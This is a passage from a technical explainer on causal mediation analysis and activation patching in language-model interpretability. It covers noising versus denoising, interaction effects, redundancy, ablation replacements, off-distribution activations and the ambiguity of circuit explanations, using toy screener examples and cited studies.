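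Let A be 1 for the workshops and 0 for the booklet. M(a) is a person's employment status under condition a, and Y(a, m) is their mental health under condition a with employment status m. To separate the two routes, researchers use Y(1, M(0)), a person's mental health if they went to the workshops but had the employment status they would have had with the booklet. For someone who would have found work only with the workshops' help, this means going to the workshops and staying unemployed. Y(1, M(0)) is a *cross-world quantity*, because its definition refers to one person under two incompatible conditions. With E for an average over people, the two effects are:

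natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The direct effect is the difference in the outcome when we change the treatment but leave the mediator as it would have been without treatment. The indirect effect is the difference when we keep the treatment and change only the mediator. When we add the two, Y(1, M(0)) cancels, leaving the total effect of the workshops.

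The *controlled direct effect* is easier to measure. The experimenter gives everyone the same employment status, for example by finding them all jobs, and then compares workshops with booklets. But *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that this effect has no matching indirect effect, so it can't be used to divide the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

Lawyers sometimes need the natural version. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, cite a 1996 US appeals court opinion. The court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. If "everything else" includes the employee's actual qualifications, the court was asking about a direct effect of race.

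### Why trials on people can't measure them

Robins and colleagues explain that to observe Y(1, M(0)) for one person, a researcher would have to give the person the booklet, record whether they found work, and then send the same person to the workshops while forcing their employment status to match the record. By then the person has already been through the first condition. A crossover trial without carryover effects is the exception, as Andrews and Didelez (2020) describe in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, because everything returns to its original state between the two conditions. Such trials are rarely possible.

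Dawid objected to comparing outcomes from two worlds, and the single outcome Y(1, M(0)) already requires two worlds. No trial produces this outcome for anyone, so according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, data can refute only trivial claims about it.

Larger trials don't help. Suppose half of people find work with the booklet. Suppose also that in another trial, researchers send everyone to the workshops and then assign jobs at random, and half of those with jobs recover from depression, as do half of those without. These results don't determine what share of people would recover if they went to the workshops but had the employment status they would have had with the booklet.

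- Everyone would, if the people who would have found work with the booklet are those who recover when employed, and the others are those who recover when unemployed.
- Nobody would, if it is the other way round.
- Half would, if the two things are unrelated.

Both trials would give the same results in all three cases. Researchers usually get a single answer by assuming *cross-world independence*, which means that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′) even when a and a′ differ. The answer then follows from the *mediation formula*, which Pearl published in 2001:

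E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a′)

The formula takes the average outcome under condition a for each value of the mediator and weights it by how often that value occurs under condition a′. In the invented example, it gives 50%.

Andrews and Didelez use a hypothetical gene to show how cross-world independence can fail undetected. Knee replacement improves older people's quality of life, perhaps partly by letting them walk faster. Suppose a gene damages the knee joint and also makes surgical wounds heal badly. Among people who don't have surgery, it slows walking but causes no surgical scars. Among people who do, it worsens scars, which lowers their quality of life, but can't affect the artificial joint. Within either group, the gene doesn't distort the relation between walking speed and quality of life, so a researcher who checks for a hidden common cause finds none.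 Yet the gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with it, which violates the assumption. Robins and colleagues describe a similar problem, involving a treatment for river blindness, that would not show up even in a trial that randomized both the treatment and the mediator.

Pearl's structural causal models for mediation normally give each variable its own independent noise, which implies cross-world independence. Robins's models assume only what some experiment could check, so they don't imply cross-world independence. Researchers draw both kinds of model with the same diagram, so Robins and colleagues argue that the claim that a diagram is "the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until the speaker says which kind of model it stands for.

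### Alternatives that stay within one world

Richardson and Robins developed *single-world intervention graphs*, which redraw a causal diagram for one stated set of interventions and label each variable accordingly. A graph for people at the workshops contains M(1) and Y(1, m) but not M(0), so the assumptions read off it don't include any about how the two worlds are related. With those assumptions alone, the data put only upper and lower bounds on the natural effects. In the invented example, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

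Another option is to ask about *interventional effects* instead, which replace a person's own M(0) with a random draw from the values that people have under condition 0. A trial could do this, but Nabi and Benkeser (2026) note in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* that the result answers a policy question about changing the mediator's distribution and may not show how the treatment works. They add that doctors would rarely impose random values on patients.

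*Separable effects* divide the treatment into components instead. Pearl had illustrated natural effects with stories of modified treatments, and Robins and colleagues develop one about nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. People who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes are then exposed to everything else in cigarettes but have the blood pressure of nonsmokers. Y(1, M(0)) describes this state, although nobody intervenes on blood pressure. If N is nicotine and O is everything else in cigarettes, the cross-world quantity equals Y(n = 0, o = 1), which a trial could measure once such cigarettes exist. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses the same approach to separate the effects of surgery from those of anesthesia.

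Nabi and Benkeser show that a suitable marker, present before treatment, could also reveal M(0). In one of their examples, the treatment is chlorinating a town's water, and the mediator is contamination at the tap. If contamination always comes from a source upstream, the presence of that source shows which households would have had contaminated water without chlorine. They don't claim that such markers exist in most settings. A researcher studying a neural network doesn't need a marker, because they can run the network under condition 0 and save the mediator's value.

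### How patching carries out the experiment

Activation patching needs two inputs. Researchers usually call the one that produces the behavior they want to explain *clean* and the other *corrupted*. Suppose a screener accepts a profile with six years of experience and rejects an otherwise identical profile with three. A researcher who wants to know what one attention head contributes can proceed as follows:

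1. Choose a measurement, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".
2. Run the network on one profile and save the head's activation.
3. Run the network on the other profile. When the computation reaches the head, replace its output with the saved numbers and let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Compare the measurement with its value in an ordinary run on the second profile.

Steps 2 and 3 are the experiment that researchers can't run on people. The profile is the treatment, the head's activation is the mediator, and the saved numbers are M(a′). Saving them leaves the weights unchanged, so nothing carries over to the next run. The patched output is Y(a, M(a′)) for this pair of profiles. The researcher measures it directly, without the mediation formula or cross-world independence. Anyone who repeats the two runs with the same arithmetic gets the same number. The network computes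 logits before any random draw, so the answer doesn't depend on a coupling.

The saved activation can come from either input. *Denoising* runs the corrupted input and restores one component's clean activation. *Noising* runs the clean input and inserts one component's corrupted activation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) says that noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance.

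Denoising and noising can give very different scores for the same component, but introductions to activation patching often reduce the result to one score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes denoising and interprets a score near 1.0 as a sign that the component is a "sufficient causal mediator".

### One component with two effects

A toy network with one component M and a bypass B, which stands for everything that reaches the output without going through M, shows why. Both M and B simply equal the input, which is 1 for the clean case and 0 for the corrupted one. The output is

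Y = M + B + 2·ReLU(M + B − 1)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with M restored (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with M corrupted (noising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect of the input is 4. Restoring M raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Corrupting M lowers the output from 4 to 1, an effect of 3. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because M and B each add 1 on their own, and together add another 2 when both are on. This extra 2 is the *interaction effect*, the part of a joint effect that neither change produces alone.

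Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for any component of a transformer. With a for the clean input and a′ for the corrupted one:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

In the toy network, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction, here 1 + 2 = 3. The total effect is the sum of the effect of M alone, the effect of the bypass alone and the interaction, here 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If a researcher applies noising to both M and the bypass, each has an effect of 3, and these add up to 6 rather than 4 because noising counts the interaction twice. With denoising, each has an effect of 1, which leaves 2 of the total effect unexplained.

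The term "natural indirect effect" has two definitions, which give different numbers here. Pearl's 2001 definition keeps the rest of the system in the baseline condition, which gives 1. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that the *pure indirect effect* and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version that gives 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele's usage, as do the definitions above for the workshops.

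The interaction in the toy network comes from the bend in the ReLU. If the formula had + 1 in place of − 1 inside the brackets, all four runs would lie on the straight part of the function. The outputs in the table would be 8, 2, 5 and 5, and the interaction would be 8 − 5 − 5 + 2 = 0. For a smooth network, the general formula is

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ holds the average curvature of the later layers in the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small when the two inputs are nearly alike or when the later layers respond almost linearly. It is hard to rule out in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every component.

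### How much the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated both effects for every attention head in several models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, on up to five tasks, and ranked the heads by each effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. In another task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to", where the correct answer is "Anna". The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names and repeated none of them. It was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on a task where the answer must be a later year than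 the one given.

The problem is mostly absent from the *compiled* networks that researchers often use to test patching methods. A program called Tracr writes the weights of these networks so that they carry out a known algorithm. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass seldom feed into the same operation. A method that ranks components correctly in these networks may still rank them badly in a trained one.

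The task with the names shows what each measure misses. Other researchers had already worked out which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads perform it and what each one does. Such a set of components is called a *circuit*. The circuit's *name mover* heads copy the right name to the output. The strongest, head 9 in layer 9, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575. But corrupting it while everything else works normally lowers performance by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th.

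Head 5 in layer 5, which helps to detect the repeated name, shows the opposite pattern. Corrupting it causes a drop of 1.082, the second-largest noising effect. Restoring it in a corrupted run adds only 0.020, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect. A researcher who kept only the 26 heads with the largest denoising effects would discard eight of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name.

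### Redundant and backup components

Aaron Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, had already warned that researchers who test one component at a time will miss redundant causes. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either one hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the simple counterfactual test, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

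The toy network behaves this way if its 2 becomes −1:

Y = M + B − ReLU(M + B − 1)

The output is now 1 when either part or both are on. Corrupting M in the clean run doesn't change the output, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that M does nothing. But restoring M in the corrupted run produces the full effect of 1. The interaction is −1.

In a variation on the story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and networks have a version of it. *Ablating* a component means replacing its normal activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what the network does without it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers ablated an attention layer in a language model and found that another attention layer then had a larger effect, which partly made up for the loss. This surprised them because layers are never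 ablated in normal use.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by subtraction. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Some of the heads that GPT-2's investigators labeled as backups fit this description. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all three name movers, the contribution of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 in layer 11 normally pushes the model towards the wrong name, with an effect of −0.36, but after the replacement it pushed towards the right one, with an effect of 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers contributed about as much as before. These three also interact negatively with the rest of the network, so a negative interaction alone doesn't show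 which components a head backs up.

A researcher has to patch several components together to find that out. A set of 26 heads contains about 67 million subsets of two or more heads, and each subset has its own interaction term, which can be large. Replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads lowered GPT-2's preference for the right name by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to that preference when the circuit works normally and subtract 1.08 when the circuit's activations are replaced.

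"Backup" suggests a component that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They had four language models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Then they varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured what later components contributed. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution E depended on the strength in a roughly linear way:

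E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the main neurons carry no signal, and γ is a constant for each component. γ was negative for 52 of the 68, so they already work against the main neurons in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight lines by fitting them at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and predicting the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

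Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on the task with the names, and seven followed the same law, all with negative γ. They chose the 81 components for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other components may follow the law less often. Where the law holds, a component's contribution depends on how strongly the researcher has disturbed another component.

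### Better tests for redundancy

As of Mueller's 2024 paper, researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not simultaneous redundancy. Mueller recommended intervening in both directions and counting a component if removing its activation weakens the behavior or inserting it produces the behavior. This test detects M in both toy networks.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea by treating a circuit as a set of logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The paper proved that noising finds every connection into AND and ADDER gates but can miss connections into OR gates. Denoising finds every connection into OR and ADDER gates but can miss those into AND gates. A connection that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, and one that only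 denoising finds belongs to an OR gate. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function.

Real heads don't always fit these categories. GPT-2 also has two heads that push it towards the wrong name. Their harm comes mostly from what they do on their own, unlike the help from the heads that detect the repeated name, and their interactions with the rest of the network reduce that harm. Because these interactions are positive, as they are for the repeated-name heads, an auditor might mistake them for AND gates.

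Philosophers have dealt with redundancy by refining the definition of a cause. Under Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition, the questioner may hold some other facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both threw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrived first and broke it. Billy's rock never touched the bottle, and the questioner may hold that fact fixed. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

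*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this definition to the predictions of neural networks. A researcher could use the same test inside a network by ablating a main component while freezing its backup at its activation from the normal run. This patch can change the output even when ablating the main component alone doesn't. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accordingly treats redundancy as a practical difficulty that careful controls can handle, rather than an objection in principle to intervening on networks.

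### Chains of dependence that break

Mueller also warns that counterfactual dependence is not *transitive*, meaning that it can hold at each link of a causal chain and fail for the chain as a whole. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

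A tiny network can do the same. Suppose component B copies component A, and the output is B − A. With A at 1, the output is 0. Patching only B to 0 changes the output to −1, so the output depends on B. Patching A to 0 changes B to 0, so B depends on A. But the output is then 0 − 0, the same as before, so the output doesn't depend on A.

Mueller expects such breaks to be common in neural networks, because a component usually affects the output along many paths. Dependence carries through an intermediate component if that component lies on every path from the earlier component to the output and the earlier component can set it to any of its values. A whole residual stream is close to such a bottleneck, but is too large a unit to explain much. Single neurons and attention heads are rarely bottlenecks.

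If researchers keep only the components that affect the final output, they can miss the early part of a mechanism. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. A published circuit for this behavior contained a *feature*, a pattern of activation, that responds to sequences, but nothing that showed where the feature came from. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's final answer. This revealed features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. Whether a component belongs to the explanation can therefore depend on what the researcher measures.

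### Asking for an output or for a share

Suppose the first toy network is a screener that answers "yes" when Y is above 2. The clean input is the successful applicant's profile, which gives an output of 4, and the corrupted input is the rejected applicant's, which gives 0. The rejected applicant would still have been rejected if M had produced the number it produced for the successful one, because Y would have been 1. The successful applicant would also have been rejected if M had produced the number it produced for the rejected one, because Y would again have been 1. The counterfactual question in each case specifies the input, the component, the replacement and the readout, so it has a determinate answer that a patched run can test.

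The question "How much did M matter to the rejection?" has no determinate answer. M accounts for a quarter of the total effect by denoising and three quarters by noising, and both are reasonable measures. Splitting the interaction equally would credit M and B with 2 each, which adds up to the total effect of 4, but the equal split is a convention that can't be tested by running the network. An auditor can avoid choosing by reporting all four outputs. Those outputs describe only one pair of profiles, and a different successful applicant could have supplied a different value for M.

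## Choices that change a patching result

Activation patching takes its replacement numbers from a second input, but people often ask about a component without a second input in mind. A rejected applicant's lawyer might ask what the screening model would have decided without a certain attention head. That question has no answer until someone specifies which numbers replace the head's output, because the later layers use those numbers to compute the decision.

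### What to put in the component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common replacements. Applied to the screener, each one answers a different question:

| Replacement for the head's output | What would the screener have decided if… |
|---|---|
| Zero | the head had added nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean over many profiles | the head had output the same average for everyone? |
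| Output for a random other profile | the head had processed someone else's profile? |
| Output for a matched profile | the head had processed this profile with one relevant detail changed? |
| Optimal constant | the head had carried no information about the profile, and its output had disturbed the rest of the network as little as possible? |

Suppose the head outputs a single number, 2 for three quarters of profiles and 6 for the rest, and the screener answers "yes" when that number is above 2.5. The head outputs 2 for this applicant, so the answer is "no". Replacing the 2 with zero leaves the answer at "no". Replacing it with the mean, 3, changes the answer to "yes", although the head never outputs 3. Replacing it with the head's output for a random other profile gives "yes" a quarter of the time. If the researcher instead chooses the constant that changes the fewest decisions across profiles,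 it can be any number below 2.5, and the answer is "no".

Zero is also less neutral than it looks. An engineer could subtract 10 from the head's output and add 10 back in the next layer. No decision would change in normal use, but setting the output to zero would now produce a "yes", because the next layer would add 10 to it. The other replacements would give the same results as before.

As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes only the information that varies among them. An average over hiring profiles still carries information that later layers can use to recognize that the text is about hiring, while an average over random web pages would not.

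### How far the results differ

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a network's performance: *deletion*, which removes information about the input, and *spoofing*, which inserts false information that may make the network handle the input like a different one or leave later layers with contradictory signals. They argue that only the damage from deletion shows how much the network relied on the component. Any constant deletes everything the component carried about the particular input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. They therefore propose *optimal ablation*, which searches for the constant that does the least damage.

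"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ways of replacing a component's activation in GPT-2 on the indirect object identification task, where the model must choose between two names. For the median component, using the optimal constant, meaning the one that harms performance least, did 11% as much damage as using zero, 18% as much as using an activation from a random prompt, and 33% as much as using the mean. The paper attributes most of the damage measured by the older methods to spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later components. The choice of replacement also changes how components rank in importance. The ranking from matched prompts had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal constants, but only 0.59 with the ranking from zeros.

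Once the researcher has fixed the set of prompts and the measure of damage, optimal ablation gives a unique answer to the question "How well could the network have done without this component?" It doesn't settle an applicant's question about what the screener would have decided in one case, because it measures the best possible performance over a set of prompts.

In some models, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports how much each replacement lowered scores on grammar tests. The two sets of results correlated at about 0.99 or higher in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In the first five models, the average activation is almost exactly zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. GPT-2, which contains the circuit researchers have studied most, often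 has averages far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where zeroing five heads hurt performance on math problems only about 1.1 times as much as replacing them with their averages did.

Ablating heads jointly instead of one at a time can change a result more than changing the replacement does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways of finding GPT-2's backup heads and scored them by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for guessing). Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. A method that ablates heads jointly scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across all four replacements tested.

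The replacement is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list. Researchers also choose:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to alter a component's output for every later component or only along one connection
- which token positions to alter
- whether to use noising or denoising
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

Researchers who reviewed seven earlier studies found that each made a different combination of choices. They conclude that a circuit's score depends partly on how it is tested.

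In a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), circuits found by the same method scored differently depending on the replacement used to find them. The score measured how far a circuit's behavior departed from the full model's, with 0 as the best. For GPT-2 on the names task, the scores were 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. But the test also used matched prompts, which may have favored circuits found with them.

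Even "set this head to zero" can be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural implementation zeroes a slice of the attention block's final output. The block has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any single head.

### States that no input produces

Patching can put a network in an internal state that ordinary inputs would not produce, called an *off-distribution activation*. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from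 the origin and therefore outside the disc. The paper proves that enough patches of this kind will leave the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They then measured three methods used on real models:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two classes of input to an activation.
- *Sparse autoencoders* rebuild an activation from a learned dictionary of features.
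- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns directions in the activation space, so that swapping the activation along those directions between two runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

An unfamiliar combination of activations can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change what that layer computes. Later layers may also use only the sign of a number, in which case replacing a 5 with a 2 creates an unfamiliar combination without changing the behavior. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that never reaches the output can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

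Their example of a harmful case translates easily to a screener. The activation is (a, b, c, d), and the next layer has three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The screener answers "yes" if the three add up to more than zero. Two kinds of profile get a "yes" and two get a "no". The average difference between the accepted and rejected profiles is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds it to each rejected profile's activation.

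| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Accepted: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Rejected: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Rejected: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First rejected, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Second rejected, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which is inactive for every real profile. A researcher who saw only the answers would think the first patch had reproduced whatever gets real applicants accepted.

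The "yes" disappears if the researcher moves the first patched activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest mixture of the two accepted activations. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the "yes". But no profile in the example produces that mixture either, and the screener rejects it even though it lies halfway between two accepted profiles. Averages can therefore also be off-distribution, including those used in mean ablation.

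A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer to their network, which the network normally gives only when a signal from elsewhere is at least 1. After the patch, a signal just above 0.75 is enough, so tests that use only weaker signals would miss the change.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty while DAS was learning its directions. The penalty grows with the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the values the patch was meant to produce. In a small artificial task, this cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept the success rate above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to distinguish them.

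### The dispute over subspace patching

This worry had already led to a dispute. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in patches that alter only one direction of an activation. The illusion can occur even in an activation made up of two numbers. The first number is 1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and −1 when it is a woman, but no later layer uses it. A later layer adds the second number to the score for "he", but that number is always 0 unless a patch changes it.

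Now suppose we patch from a "man" sentence, (1, 0), into a "woman" sentence, (−1, 0), along the diagonal between the two axes. The activations are 1.41 apart in that direction, so the patch adds 1 to each number in the second activation, giving (0, 1). The score for "he" goes up because the patch carries the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the score, into the second number, which affects the score but otherwise never varies. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores gender along the diagonal. Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the score unchanged.

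Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction the network really uses may also run partly along directions that later layers ignore, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parasite Features*. A patch that does the same is therefore not necessarily wrong. Wu and colleagues also disputed how often the illusion arises in practice, and argued that a DAS explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the output. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, was an author on both sides of the dispute.

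*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) takes the view that the dispute goes away once each side states the purpose of its explanation. That is enough for a user who wants to control the model, but it leaves open how often a successful patch reveals the route the network takes without patching. This matters to anyone explaining a decision the network has already made.

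### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the wrong mechanism. To create cases where this can be checked, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so it stays inactive and doesn't change the model's behavior unless a patch pushes the activation past the threshold. Liu and Chen then reran the patch with the pathway switched off. If the answer reverted, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

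The experiments included more than 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and between singular and plural verbs. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones were worse than guessing at detecting patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes through the planted pathways were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a pathway.

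Liu and Chen's own detector instead forces every neuron in the later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision is lost. When the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, this detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00. It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards natural patterns raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85. But on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

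DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with pathways that affect individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task still came through the planted pathways.

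In models without planted pathways, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard patches. It flagged more in Qwen2.5-7B when DAS could not use the main directions, including 49 of 154 successes on the verb task. The low rate for standard patches is reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In tests with planted pathways, the detector caught at least 80% of the wrong-mechanism successes of that kind, but under 3% of those that relied on unusual combinations.

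### Large parts or small ones

Asking which parts of a model were responsible for an answer requires specifying how large a part is. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits in five models on six tasks, first among attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, then among single neurons.

The large parts were consistent across a task's examples but hardly specific to the task. With one search method, a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With neurons, removing a task's own did far more damage than removing another task's, but only 4% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. A list of the large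 parts a model uses for addition would therefore be stable but also serve other tasks, while a list of neurons would be specific to addition but change from sum to sum.

The search method also mattered. Two automatic methods, applied to the same task with the network divided into the same large parts, found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components. This was less than the 56% shared by the first method's circuits for two different tasks. Li and Subramani mostly used zeros as replacements, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with means.

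### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Knowing which parts make up a circuit isn't enough to know what they compute. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests identify a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

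They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One candidate computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks whether both hold. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either holds. For each, they looked for groups of neurons where swapping activations between inputs had exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

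The question "What would the network have output if it had judged 'A or B' to be false?" makes sense only under the first algorithm, because the second has no such intermediate step. The tests give no reason to prefer either algorithm. Even under the first, different ways of matching the algorithm to the network may place the step in different neurons, so the researcher has to specify which activations to change.

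Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because several are often equally simple. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

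### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The second approach is an example of *causal abstraction*, in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Language models rarely store a variable in one neuron, so researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. A patch then swaps those coordinates between two runs and converts the result back into activations. DAS originally allowed only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps.

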